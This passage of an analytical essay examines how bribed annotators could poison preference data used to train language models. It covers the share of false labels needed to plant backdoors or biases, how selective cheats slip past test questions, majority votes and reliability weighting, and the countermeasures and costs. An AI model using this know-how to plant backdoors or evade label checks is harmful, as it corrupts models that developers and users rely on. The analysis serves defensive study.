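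The attack was much less effective when the model had to answer in its own words. When 200 of 2,000 ratings were malicious, the model wrote insecure code in 60% of its solutions, but it did not repeat the false news or claims about an invented animal. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were malicious, only 16% of its answers contained the false claim. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to encourage something a model already does sometimes than to teach it something new. With DPO, the attack affected only 5% of open-ended answers.

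If a developer trains on users' ratings, an outsider could submit malicious ratings for the price of a chatbot account, without having to bribe an annotator who might report the offer.

Other results suggest that the share of false labels matters more than their absolute number. Yang and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues (2025), in which the number of false comparisons an attacker must add grows in proportion to the dataset. Rando and Tramèr found that training twice on data with 3% false labels produced a weaker backdoor than training once on data with 5%, although the model saw more false labels in total. But repeating an example is not equivalent to adding a new one, and they tested only one dataset size, so their experiment cannot settle the question.

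### From labels to people

If a project splits 100,000 comparisons evenly among 50 annotators, each annotator judges 2,000. One per cent of the labels is then half of one annotator's output, and 5% is the output of two and a half annotators.

| Aim | Experiment | Share falsified | Annotators in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise or criticism of one subject | Baumgärtner and colleagues | 1% to 4.6% | 0.5 to 2.3 |
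| Longer answers | Wang and colleagues | 5% | 2.5 |
| Backdoor for one harmful topic | Rando and Tramèr | 3% | 1.5 |
| Backdoor for any harmful request | Rando and Tramèr | 5% | 2.5 |
| The same backdoor, most influential labels | Pathmanathan and colleagues | 0.5% | 0.25 |
| More harmful answers in general | Pathmanathan and colleagues | 25% to 50% | 12.5 to 25 |

Three recruits would be enough for most of these aims. If one person in five accepts, the briber has to approach 15 people, and at the 2% reporting rate in the earlier examples, there is a 26% chance that at least one of them reports the offer. The briber could not do general damage, because only ten of the 50 annotators would accept, and together they produce 20% of the labels.

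These numbers are minimums because they apply only if recruits falsify every label they submit. An annotator who was wrong 2,000 times in a row would stand out. If recruits falsified one label in ten to avoid attention, it would take 25 of them, half the project's annotators, to falsify 5% of the labels. If each comparison were given to several annotators, even more recruits would be needed.

Recruits also have to be assigned comparisons on the subject that the briber cares about. If 2% of the comparisons concern that subject, each annotator would label 40 of them. Three recruits would then control 120 relevant labels, or 0.12% of the dataset, and honest annotators would supply almost 16 times as many labels on that subject.

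What a recruit can do depends largely on who writes the prompts. In the Anthropic dataset, annotators wrote their own, so a recruit could have made all 2,000 of their prompts about one subject or put a cue in each. On Project Lily, the prompts come from real ChatGPT users, so a recruit can't add a cue and therefore can't plant the kind of backdoor that Rando and Tramèr did.

In a large project, the number of annotators an outsider would have to bribe depends heavily on whether the attack needs a fixed share of the labels or a fixed number. With 10 million comparisons, 5% of the labels would be the full output of 250 annotators, at 2,000 labels each. If the roughly 2,100 false labels that worked for Rando and Tramèr were enough at any scale, one annotator could supply nearly all of them.

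### Would it work on a commercial model?

Almost all of these experiments used open models with at most 14 billion parameters. Larger models were not consistently safer in any of the studies that compared them, so size alone is not a good reason to expect commercial models to resist. Souly and colleagues also poisoned one commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, using example answers rather than preference labels, and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered most.

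A better reason for doubt is that most of the experiments stop once the model has learned from the poisoned data, whereas a commercial developer may go on to train it on other data. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, one of their backdoors gradually weakened. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that a reward model trained on clean data seldom chose the planted answers unless most of the available answers were already poisoned. A developer that buys example answers and preference labels from different vendors might therefore get some protection.

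A model can also learn the false labels without acting on them much. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes two small models trained with DPO on data in which 10% of the comparisons were poisoned. Training raised the share of poisoned comparisons in which the models favoured the attacker's answer from less than 7% to about 99%, but the attack had only limited success on new prompts. DPO teaches a model to rate one answer above another, which doesn't necessarily make it likely to write the higher-rated one.

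Developers may filter out some false labels before training, but Pathmanathan and colleagues found that filters designed for image recognition mostly failed. The best one caught 60% of the well-chosen false labels but did poorly on randomly chosen ones. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO that tolerate a limited number of reversed labels, so a developer would not have to find every one.

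Some training now uses no preference labels. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that when fixed rules score a model's answers, for example by checking whether its code runs, false preference labels cannot affect that training. But people still write many of the tests and rubrics used for scoring, and none of these experiments measured how many bad tests or rubrics a briber would need.

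## How checking labels raises the cost

Vendors try to remove bad labels and dismiss the people who submit them. In most of the poisoning experiments, by contrast, false labels went straight into training. Checking labels can increase the number of annotators an outsider has to bribe, and it determines q, the detection probability in the bribe formula. The basic techniques are well known, but vendors rarely publish the details. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey of the field, notes that most platforms build their methods into proprietary systems.

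### Test questions and reviewers

Hidden test questions are tasks with known answers that the vendor mixes into ordinary work. They are good at catching people who don't read the tasks, because someone who picks at random between two answers has less than a 1% chance of getting at least 16 of 20 test questions right.

Test questions work badly against a worker who lies about only one subject. If 2% of the questions concern that subject, there is a 67% chance that it won't come up in any of the 20 test questions. A worker who lies only when a backdoor's cue is present would pass them all, because the vendor doesn't know the cue. Test questions also need a clear answer, so they leave out the close calls, where a false label is easiest to excuse. *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) notes that finding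 enough questions with known answers can also be difficult and expensive.

Senior reviewers can spot nonsense, AI-written text and choices that contradict the instructions, even without a known answer to check against. Some projects also make annotators explain their choices. Figures on how often reviewers at today's vendors catch false labels are hard to find, but an experiment suggests that written explanations are a weak safeguard. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 online workers chose between pairs of AI answers and then justified each choice. On a fifth of the trials, the justification page secretly showed the answer they had rejected. The workers failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and the reasons they gave were as long as those for their real choices and took as long to write. If honest people can sincerely defend an answer they rejected, a bribed annotator can probably defend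 one too.

### Three votes instead of one

Redundancy means giving the same item to several annotators and combining their answers, usually by majority vote. Suppose a vendor collects three votes per item from annotators it assigns at random, and an outsider has bribed a share f of them. The chance that all three voters are recruits is f³, and the chance that exactly two are is 3f²(1 − f). The share of items the recruits flip is therefore

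3f²(1 − f) + f³ = 3f² − 2f³

To flip 1% of the items, an attacker has to bribe about 5.9% of the annotators, compared with 1% when each item gets a single label. The vendor also needs three times as many annotators to label the same number of items in the same time. The number of people the attacker has to bribe therefore rises about eighteenfold, while the cost of labelling triples. The table applies these ratios to a project that would need 1,000 annotators if each item got a single label.

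| Votes per item | Annotators | Recruits needed to flip 1% | Recruits needed to flip 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 50 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 177 | 406 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 528 | 946 |

Redundant labeling protects best against small attacks. If each item's label is decided by a majority vote of three annotators, an outsider who wants to flip 5% of the items must recruit about eight times as many annotators as when only one person labels each item.

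The extra bribes are cheap. Paying 177 recruits $9 each costs about $1,600 a week instead of $90, while the vendor's wage bill, at $100 a week per worker, rises from $100,000 to $300,000. But if one person in five accepts, the attacker has to approach 885 people to recruit 177, and at the 2% reporting rate in the earlier examples, about 18 of them would report the offer.

These numbers assume that recruits always vote for the same false answer and that honest annotators are always right. If recruits acted separately and picked different targets, they would rarely outvote anyone. But honest annotators are often wrong, or at least often disagree, which helps the outsider a lot.

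### How often honest annotators disagree

Vendors measure disagreement with agreement scores. The vendor Digital Divide Data explains that two people choosing between two answers will match half the time by chance, so raw agreement looks better than it is. The usual correction is a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

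In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, a kappa of about 0.43, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.35 for the arts.

Other studies found agreement ranging from somewhat higher to much lower. In *TaP* (2025), people agreed close to 80% of the time on 300 sampled comparisons. In the Anthropic dataset that many of the poisoning experiments used, annotators and researchers agreed 63% of the time, and the workers in Wu's experiment matched the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time. Agreement also falls when there are more options or more people. Three annotators choosing among four labels all agreed on 39% of items in *SocialArena* (2026), and five annotators all agreed on about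 a quarter in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026).

Much of this disagreement reflects differences of opinion rather than error. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats an honest label as a random draw from the opinions of a population, so if 30% of people prefer the less popular answer, 30% of honest labels will favour it.

Honest disagreement weakens redundancy because a single recruit can win a vote when one of the other two voters happens to take the same side. The experts' 71.4% agreement is consistent with each of them independently picking the better answer about 83% of the time. At that rate, a majority of three honest experts picks the worse answer on 8% of items, and replacing one of them with a recruit who always votes for the worse answer raises this to 32%. Moving an extra 1% of items then takes about 1.4% of the annotators, compared with 5.9%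 if honest annotators always agreed. Going from one vote to three therefore multiplies the number of recruits needed by about 3.4 rather than 18. If the disagreement is concentrated in items where honest opinion splits evenly, the factor is nearly five. Redundancy therefore protects factual questions with a clear answer much better than matters of taste or politics.

### Honest mistakes as cover

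Disagreement also makes bribed annotators harder to identify. On 100 randomly chosen test questions, an honest annotator who errs on 5% of items would get about five wrong, and so would an otherwise perfect annotator who cheats on 5%.

With preference labels, the difference is even harder to see. Suppose a reviewer re-judges an annotator's work, and both pick the better answer 83% of the time when they are honest. They will disagree on about 29% of items, or about 31% if the annotator deliberately picks the worse answer on 5% of items. The vendor would have to review roughly 1,100 of the annotator's labels before that gap reached two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. In the earlier example, that is more than half of everything the annotator produced. Even then, about 230 honest people in a workforce of 10,000 would look at least as bad by chance.

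A vendor could do better by looking for patterns in each annotator's mistakes. An honest annotator's errors should be spread over many subjects, while those of someone bribed to praise one company would all concern that company. But the vendor has to guess which pattern to look for, and an honest annotator's political views or favourite brands could produce a similar one.

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested how well common filters find bad annotators from their answers alone. It used two datasets in which other checks had already identified "spammers", people who answer without doing the task properly. One had 19 spammers among 123 people rating harmful language, and the other had 40 among 207 Mechanical Turk workers. Most spammers' answers were statistically indistinguishable from honest ones. The spammers who stood out tended to repeat the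 same answer, while the filters mostly looked for randomness.

The filters often removed honest people with minority opinions instead of spammers. They did best when they removed fewer than 5% of annotators, and on the Mechanical Turk data none of them classified people more accurately than removing nobody. Spammers want to save effort and may not bother to hide, so bribed annotators could be even harder to find. If a vendor removed only 5% of its annotators, an outsider who had bribed 5.9% would still have some recruits left, even if everyone removed had been bribed.

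Stricter filtering can distort the data more than an attack would. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators from existing datasets, which reversed the majority's view on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who wants a wide range of opinions therefore has good reason to tolerate outliers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers did so in 2022. They banned a few people for very poor work but, unlike OpenAI's researchers that year, did not filter annotators by agreement. They hoped varied data would be worth as much as a smaller, more carefully checked set. Both companies may have changed their methods since.

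### Single labels and small groups of experts

Agreement scores and majority votes require more than one person to label each item. Wu writes that the standard training method implicitly assumes one annotation per comparison is enough. When an item has only one label, the vendor has to rely on test questions, reviewers and whatever it can infer from the annotator's other work.

It is often hard to have several experts do the same task. Collecting three opinions from people paid $40 an hour triples a large bill, and there may not be three suitable people. Rubrics and ideal answers also can't be tallied like votes, since two experts can write very different ones that are both good.

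A small pool also gives each bribed annotator more influence. The experts who compared the AI-written reports came from a pool of 16. If a vendor assigned three of the 16 to each item at random, an outsider who bribed two of them would control the vote on 2.5% of items, and one who bribed three would control 7%. A single bribed expert could also decide items on which the two honest experts disagreed. Two or three specialists may cost more to bribe than the same number of generalists, but the outsider would have far fewer people to approach than the 885 in the three-vote example.

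### Estimating who is reliable

A simple majority vote gives a careless annotator the same weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rate without knowing the truth, for medical records in which observers had noted different things about the same patient. Many systems are still based on this method, and the labelling company Toloka includes it in its software.

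The method starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority's choice. It then calculates how often each annotator gives each possible answer when the provisional answer is A and when it is B. It uses these error rates to recalculate how likely each answer is to be correct for each item, and repeats the two steps until the numbers barely change.

Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, and A and B are equally likely to begin with. If the first votes for A and the others vote for B, the odds in favour of A are

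(0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4

A majority vote would choose B, but this method gives A an 80% chance of being right. It works well against annotators who guess and against a lone saboteur who always picks the worse answer, because the opposite of the saboteur's vote is good evidence of the right answer.

But weighting votes by reliability can make a selective cheat more powerful. A recruit who labels carefully except on one subject earns a high reliability score, which gives their labels more weight on that subject too. In the example, if the recruit were the annotator with the 90% score, the false label would outweigh two honest votes. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes a similar problem with honest workers. When workers are experts on only one type of item, Dawid and Skene's method can do worse than a simple majority vote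 because it gives those workers too much weight on the other type. Scoring annotators separately for each subject would help, but each score would be based on fewer labels.

Such methods can hold up well against less subtle sabotage. *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) simulated a workforce of 40 ordinary workers and 5 experts, then added up to 40 saboteurs. Two methods that estimated reliability stayed accurate until saboteurs made up about 35% of the workforce, although their results became more erratic. A cruder weighted vote did worse than a simple majority once saboteurs reached about 30%.

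### Workers who coordinate

Most of these methods assume that annotators make mistakes independently, but recruits who follow one briber's instructions make the same mistakes. Random assignment limits the damage by making it unlikely that two recruits judge the same item. On platforms where workers choose their own tasks, a group of recruits could choose the same tasks.

Workers can also defeat hidden test questions by coordinating. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini) showed that workers who share information can recognise many of the questions, because a vendor has only a limited set. Varying the questions in several ways did not prevent this. The researchers also tested their system with data from a real platform, in an experiment that involved no sabotage. The workers spent more time on the test questions without neglecting the rest, so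 the overall quality of the work rose.

Jagabathula and colleagues developed a method to find workers whose answers don't fit the general pattern. When workers disagree on an item, the method gives each side one penalty point, split equally among the workers on that side, so a lone dissenter gets the whole point while two people in the majority get half each. It treats workers with high average penalties as suspects. Across five real datasets, removing up to ten workers with this method or a related one improved the accuracy of standard ways of combining labels by 9.8% on average.

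The method depends on most workers being honest. A proof also shows that sometimes no method can tell saboteurs apart from an equal number of honest workers. In that proof, the saboteurs know everyone else's labels and have unlimited computing power, so the result is a worst case that a few bribed annotators could hardly achieve.

*Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (Kleindessner and Awasthi, 2018) presents a method that can estimate every worker's error rate even if almost half the workers collude perfectly. But it requires the other workers to err independently, and each to have the same error rate on every task. Honest preference annotators don't behave like this, since they disagree far more on close calls than on obvious ones.

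### Checks after the labels arrive

Developers can also look for bad data themselves. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several filters on 5,040 harmless examples mixed with 100 malicious ones, and even the best filter missed most of the malicious ones. The filters could examine the text of these examples, which were answers to mathematics problems, but a false preference label has no text of its own to examine.

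Testing the finished reward model may not reveal the problem either. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset at random, one reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, too little to prompt an investigation. More sensitive tests could detect the change, but they required training several models or having a version known to be clean. Wu also describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, that gave nearly half of its examples a different preferred answer from the one the corrected scores would give. Nobody noticed the bug until someone inspected the data by hand, months after its release.

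Another approach is to limit the damage during training. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) note that standard methods treat a 3–2 vote exactly like a 5–0 vote. They estimate each annotator's reliability as Dawid and Skene did, then give a comparison less influence on the model when reliable annotators disagree about it. This requires several labels per item, and an outvoted recruit can still have some effect. If five annotators are equally reliable, one false vote turns 5–0 into 4–1 and cuts the comparison's consistency score from 1 to 0.28. However, even an evenly split comparison keeps at least half the maximum weight.

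*RE-PO* (2025) similarly reduces the influence of suspicious labels during training. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues designed TriTrust-PBRL specifically for annotators who systematically give wrong answers. It learns how much to trust each annotator while it learns the reward model.

Defences against deliberate attacks on preference labels are still new. In October 2026, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* identified a gap in research on protecting models that train on a fixed set of labels, because most earlier work dealt with random mistakes. Some methods for combining people's preferences may increase a dishonest labeller's influence. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that under one such method, a single dishonest labeller can in the worst case do unlimited damage by exaggerating a preference about something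 nobody else cares about.

### What announced audits did in Indonesia

A check that catches few cheats can still be useful if it deters cheating. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes the best evidence on this, an Indonesian road-building experiment. Officials in the villages certain to be audited knew this before construction began.

About 28% of reported road spending was missing in villages without a guaranteed audit, compared with 19% in audited villages. One analysis of the road data gave a smaller, statistically uncertain drop of 4.8 percentage points. The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the inspections themselves, because villages audited only after construction improved as much as those also visited during it. In the working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken judged that the savings more than justified the cost.

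Almost a fifth of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of villages, but mostly procedural faults such as missing receipts, which could not prove theft. A vendor's reviewers would have the same difficulty with a suspicious set of labels. Guaranteeing a review therefore does not bring q in the bribe formula anywhere near 100%.

Officials also cheated where it was hardest to check. Even without the audits, they overstated the quantity of sand and stone rather than the price, which anyone could look up. When audits were certain, officials' relatives became more likely to get paid jobs on the project, and the auditors did not examine hiring. If a vendor announced strict checks on preference labels, an outsider might instead bribe annotators to corrupt rubrics or example answers.

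Auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting, so an official risked public disgrace even though prosecution was rare. The audits had the most effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. Public disgrace is a much weaker threat to an annotator who works from home under somebody else's name, on a project that may end next week.

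## What each countermeasure does to the price

Checking labels is one way to make bribery more expensive. A vendor can also change how it pays, assigns and identifies its annotators, and a developer can change where it buys labels or use software to produce some of them. With the formula for the lowest acceptable bribe, we can compare many of these measures by how much each one changes that amount.

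### Why the effects multiply

The worker in the earlier example earned $20 a week more than they could elsewhere, had a 90% chance of keeping the job each week and faced a 5% chance of detection. If we ignore guilt and legal penalties, this worker would accept $9 for a week of false labels.

| Change | Detection × further weeks × weekly premium | Lowest acceptable bribe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% × 9 × $20 | $9 |
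| Job premium doubles | 5% × 9 × $40 | $18 |
| Weekly chance of keeping the job rises to 0.98 | 5% × 49 × $20 | $49 |
| Detection probability rises to 50% | 50% × 9 × $20 | $90 |
| All three | 50% × 49 × $40 | $980 |

Raising the worker's weekly chance of keeping the job from 90% to 98% cuts the chance of losing it from 10% to 2%, so the worker can expect 49 more weeks of work instead of 9.

The three changes add $9, $40 and $81 to the bribe when made separately, a total of $130, but $971 when made together. The combined increase is larger because the worker's expected loss is the product of the three quantities being changed, so each change enlarges the effect of the others. If the job pays no more than the worker's alternative, the premium is zero, and even certain detection adds nothing to the bribe unless the worker faces some other penalty.

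Every input is an assumption, so the figures show proportions, not what real annotators would charge. Guilt makes the proportional increase smaller, because the formula adds moral cost (M) instead of multiplying by it. If M is $20, the three changes raise the bribe from $29 to $1,000, a factor of about 34, compared with 109 if M is zero. The assumed 50% weekly chance of detection is also far higher than reviewers could achieve against careful cheating on preference labels.

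### Higher, steadier and later pay

Raising pay costs the vendor far more than it costs the briber. With 1,000 annotators, doubling a $20 weekly premium costs the vendor an extra $20,000 a week, while a briber who needs ten recruits pays $180 a week instead of $90. Higher pay makes sense only if it also brings better work or makes people more reluctant to cheat, as it seemed to in van Veldhuizen's bribery game. The wage studies suggest that higher pay has little effect where nobody checks the work.

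A vendor can offer steadier work without a larger wage bill by giving the same amount of work to fewer people. Outlier seems to do nearly the opposite. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* ("Exploited and surveilled"; Carrer, 2026) describes how it releases tasks in batches that many workers see at once. Whoever clicks first gets the task, and the others earn nothing while they wait. A former worker called Clara said she hurried through each task so that nobody else would take the next one.

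Concentrating the work has drawbacks. If half as many annotators each stay twice as long, an outsider needs half as many recruits to control the same share of the labels, and makes half as many approaches that somebody might report. A vendor that promises steady work also has to pay for idle weeks when a client cancels a project.

Deferred pay is a version of Becker and Stigler's bond that doesn't require a deposit. Suppose a vendor holds back $10 of each week's $100 and pays it out at the end of the project unless it catches the worker cheating. After ten weeks the worker stands to lose $100 in deferred pay, which raises the lowest acceptable bribe from $9 to $14 without changing the vendor's wage bill.

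But a new worker has almost nothing at stake, and withholding a tenth of their pay is hardest on the poorest workers. The vendor also profits from false accusations. The Indian contractor who lost $20 to $30 in earnings when Outlier suspended their account would have little reason to trust such a scheme, and the threat of losing withheld pay doesn't deter workers who never expect to receive it. A third party could hold the money instead, although somebody would still have to settle disputes.

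### Rotating annotators and reviewers

Public bodies sometimes rotate staff to keep officials from forming lasting corrupt relationships. Customs services, for example, transfer officers between offices at regular intervals (U4). The German government issued a similar directive in 1998, and *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested the idea in a laboratory in Bonn. The final version of the paper appeared in 2004 as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*.

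The game was much like van Veldhuizen's later one, with the same small risk of losing everything. A player acting as a firm could send an official up to nine units of play money, and the official received three times the amount. If the official chose the harmful option, the firm gained 20 extra units, but the official lost 6 and each of the 16 other people in the session lost 3. In an earlier experiment, the same pairs had played all 30 rounds. Abbink instead gave 54 new participants a randomly chosen partner in each round.

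The average bribe offer fell from 2.93 units to 1.65, and the share of rounds in which officials chose the harmful option fell from 43% to 14%. Firms could no longer reward a helpful official in the next round, and officials who had taken a bribe were less likely to do what the firm wanted.

In later experiments, rotation affected officials more consistently than bribers. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, participants from both countries who played officials more often took the money and gave nothing back when they were matched with strangers. The Germans who played firms anticipated this and offered fewer bribes. In *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle* (2020), rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them.

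Moving annotators between projects would reduce the number of useful labels that each recruit can supply. If annotators spend a quarter of their time on the project the outsider cares about, the outsider needs about four times as many recruits, each still costing $9 a week. Rotation would not break up a bribery scheme as it did in the game, where a firm could deal only with the official it met that round, because an outsider can keep messaging an annotator after a transfer. The vendor would also have to teach every annotator four sets of instructions, and the quality of the work may suffer.

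Abbink's result applies better to reviewers. A recruit whose work always goes to the same reviewer could share the bribe with that person every week. If the vendor picks a reviewer at random for each batch, the recruit would have to approach one stranger after another, and any of them could report the offer. Random assignment costs very little on a large project, but an expert project may have only two or three people qualified to review.

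### Bonuses that a briber cannot predict

A vendor could also make it harder for a briber to know how much to offer. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) models a regulator that relies on an inspector to report polluters. The regulator catches a false report with probability q and dismisses the inspector, who loses a wage w, so the inspector accepts any bribe above q × w. A polluter who knows the wage can offer just over that amount. If the regulator varies the wage at random and only the inspector knows it, the polluter has to guess. In a simple version of the model, random wages cut the cost of deterring crime by more than 50% under plausible assumptions.

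In annotation, the closest equivalent to the inspector is the reviewer. Suppose a vendor pays each reviewer a bonus, which the reviewer loses if the vendor catches them approving false labels for money. If all the bonuses are the same and no reviewer would take less than $50, a briber pays $50. The vendor could spend the same total on unequal bonuses, so that half the reviewers would take $10 and the other half nothing below $90. If a refusal leads to a report that costs the briber $1,000, a briber who can't tell the two groups apart would lose $505 on average by offering a reviewer $10, and so would do better to offer $90.

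The result reverses if a refusal doesn't harm the briber. An anonymous briber abroad could offer every reviewer $10, work with the half who accept, and pay a fifth of what equal bonuses would have required. Secret bonuses therefore protect against a briber who needs one particular reviewer and fears exposure, but they could help a briber who can choose among hundreds of reviewers.

Ortner and Chassang found another way random incentives can backfire. People already differ in how reluctant they are to take a bribe, and a briber can't see those differences either. If few people are barely reluctant and the number of people rises with the level of reluctance, adding randomness does more harm than good. This may well be true of annotators. The bonuses would also be hard to keep secret among workers who share chat channels, and those who discovered they earned less for the same work would have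 a new grievance.

### Paying people to report offers

A reward for reporting an offer raises the lowest bribe a worker will accept, because taking the bribe means giving up the reward. If a worker expects $40 for a report, that minimum rises from $9 to $49, the same increase as from the much steadier job. The whole $40 counts because the worker is certain to lose it, whereas the risk of dismissal is only 5%. The vendor pays nothing until somebody reports an offer.

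Rewards also make exposure more likely. In the earlier example, an outsider who approached fifty people had a 64% chance of being reported if each person had a 2% chance of reporting. If each person's chance were 10%, the outsider's chance of being reported would be over 99%. A worker could even take the bribe and then report it for the reward, so the briber would still risk being reported by anyone who accepted.

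Some workers would invent bribe offers to collect the reward for reporting them, so the vendor would need evidence before paying. A vendor that fears losing its client may also not want the reports. A reporting line shared by several developers could avoid this problem, since annotators could use it without knowing which developer they were working for.

Retaliation is a more serious problem. A companion study by Chassang and Padró i Miquel examines wrongdoers who threaten likely whistle-blowers. If a vendor investigates only when somebody reports, and does so immediately, the people it investigates can guess who reported them. The vendor therefore has to make its response less revealing, for instance by also investigating some teams that nobody has reported. This matters most when team leaders take part, as they allegedly did at TaskUs, because they have much more power over a worker than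 a stranger on a messaging app does.

The number of reports is a poor measure of success. Ortner and Chassang point out that reports can fall because fewer people misbehave, or because more of those who should report them have taken money to keep quiet.

### Identity checks and the way back in

The lowest acceptable bribe in the table, $980, applies only if a dismissed worker cannot return. A worker who can buy another account and get the same work again loses at most the price of the account. At the earlier estimate of $340 per account, the loss from dismissal falls from $1,960 to $340, and the lowest acceptable bribe falls from $980 to $170.

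The outsider could buy accounts instead of bribing anyone. If the vendor detected half of all cheats each week, an account would last about two weeks and, by the earlier estimates, cost between $95 and $410 a week. Few outsiders would then pay an annotator $980. Identity checks that make accounts harder to replace therefore preserve the value of the other measures. They would add little in the base case, where dismissal costs the worker only $180, less than a new account. But they could raise s, the chance of a penalty beyond dismissal, since a vendor that knows who used an account can report that person.

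Identity checks can exclude honest workers who lack the right documents or fail an automated test. They also require storing passport and face scans, which someone could steal or bribe an employee to copy, as happened with Coinbase's customer records. According to Popular AI, Outlier's privacy policy lets the company keep verification data for up to two years after its last contact with a worker.

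### The complaints about Outlier

On 27 October 2026 the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands, over its monitoring of Outlier workers. According to *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026), each complaint represents one worker, and all five allege that Outlier puts trackers on workers' devices, makes workers go through repeated biometric checks by a company called Persona, and ignores requests for their own data. No regulator had ruled on the allegations when Rijo wrote.

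The complaints build on research by DiPLab, which studies platform labour, and Reversing.Works, a collective that analyses software on workers' behalf. Their report, *Surveillance at Scale*, came out on 15 October and drew on 35 interviews. Carrer says the report identified 16 tracking tools, while Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), relaying a Reuters story, says the complaints cite up to 19. The trackers allegedly recorded keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, in enough detail to replay a whole work session as a video. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) calls this a clear violation of data protection rights.

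Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate", according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). The company said that it discloses its practices and that contributors consent to them. It said it uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect client confidentiality and pay workers accurately, and that workers themselves switch on a separate screen-recording tool that some projects use.

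Popular AI found that Scale's notice about the screen-recording tool complicates this defence. In the notice, Scale cites its "legitimate interests" as the legal basis for recording under EU data protection law, rather than workers' consent. Workers may refuse to be recorded, but then they cannot do paid sessions on projects that require it.

### Does surveillance catch bribed annotators?

The screen-recording tool takes an image about once a minute, which could show someone copying answers from a chatbot. It would be much less useful against bribery, because a deliberately wrong choice looks the same on screen as an honest mistake. The images might help an investigator who already suspected someone, but Scale says it deletes them after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and false labels may take months to affect a released model.

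Trackers that send data to TikTok, LinkedIn or Facebook, as noyb alleges Outlier's do, would not help detect false labels. They might help a briber find a particular project's workers if data on who works on which tasks leaked. Hidden tracking also deters nobody until someone exposes it, and then it may mainly anger workers.

That anger could cancel the benefit. If monitoring raised the detection probability from 5% to 10%, it would add $9 to the bribe in the base case. If it also lowered a worker's moral cost by more than $9, that worker would become cheaper to bribe. Burbano and Chiles found that a threat of monitoring made gig workers feel less trusted. *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), based on interviews and Reddit posts, found that workers responded to surveillance by commiserating and by using technical tricks against it. Neither study shows that monitored workers take more bribes,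 and Jensen and colleagues found that more visible monitoring improved some of the work of remote staff in Kenya. Monitoring plausibly makes workers resentful, but nobody has shown that this outweighs the gain in detection.

The effect of wrongful dismissals on the lowest acceptable bribe is easier to estimate. Suppose monitoring doubles the detection probability to 10% in the steadier job, where the weekly chance of keeping the job is 0.98, but the vendor also wrongly dismisses 2% of honest workers each week. Workers can then expect only about 24 more weeks of work instead of 49, so the lowest bribe they would accept stays at about $49 despite the added monitoring. Scale's notice says that automated detections can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single image. If many of those detections are wrong, workers have less reason to stay honest.

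### What European platform law allows

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put its rules into national law. Private companies generally don't have to follow a directive until it is in national law, so annotators in a country that missed the deadline may have to wait. The directive probably covers Outlier's European workers, because its rules on automated management protect self-employed people as well as employees and apply to work done in the EU wherever the platform is based.

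Platforms may not use automated systems to process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, or to collect data while workers are neither working nor offering to work. Platforms must also tell workers what they monitor. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account, and the worker can demand the reasons and a review. These rules make enforcement slower and more expensive, but if they prevent wrongful suspensions, they also make honest workers' jobs more secure, which gives those workers more to lose by taking a bribe.

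The rule on biometric data could help an outsider who buys accounts, because it bars a platform from identifying a worker by searching a database of many people's faces. Such a search would be an obvious way to discover that one person is behind several accounts, or that a dismissed worker has returned under another name. Without it, vendors would have to rely more on payment details, documents and patterns in the work. A platform may still compare a worker's face with the one it already holds for that account, if the check is otherwise lawful.

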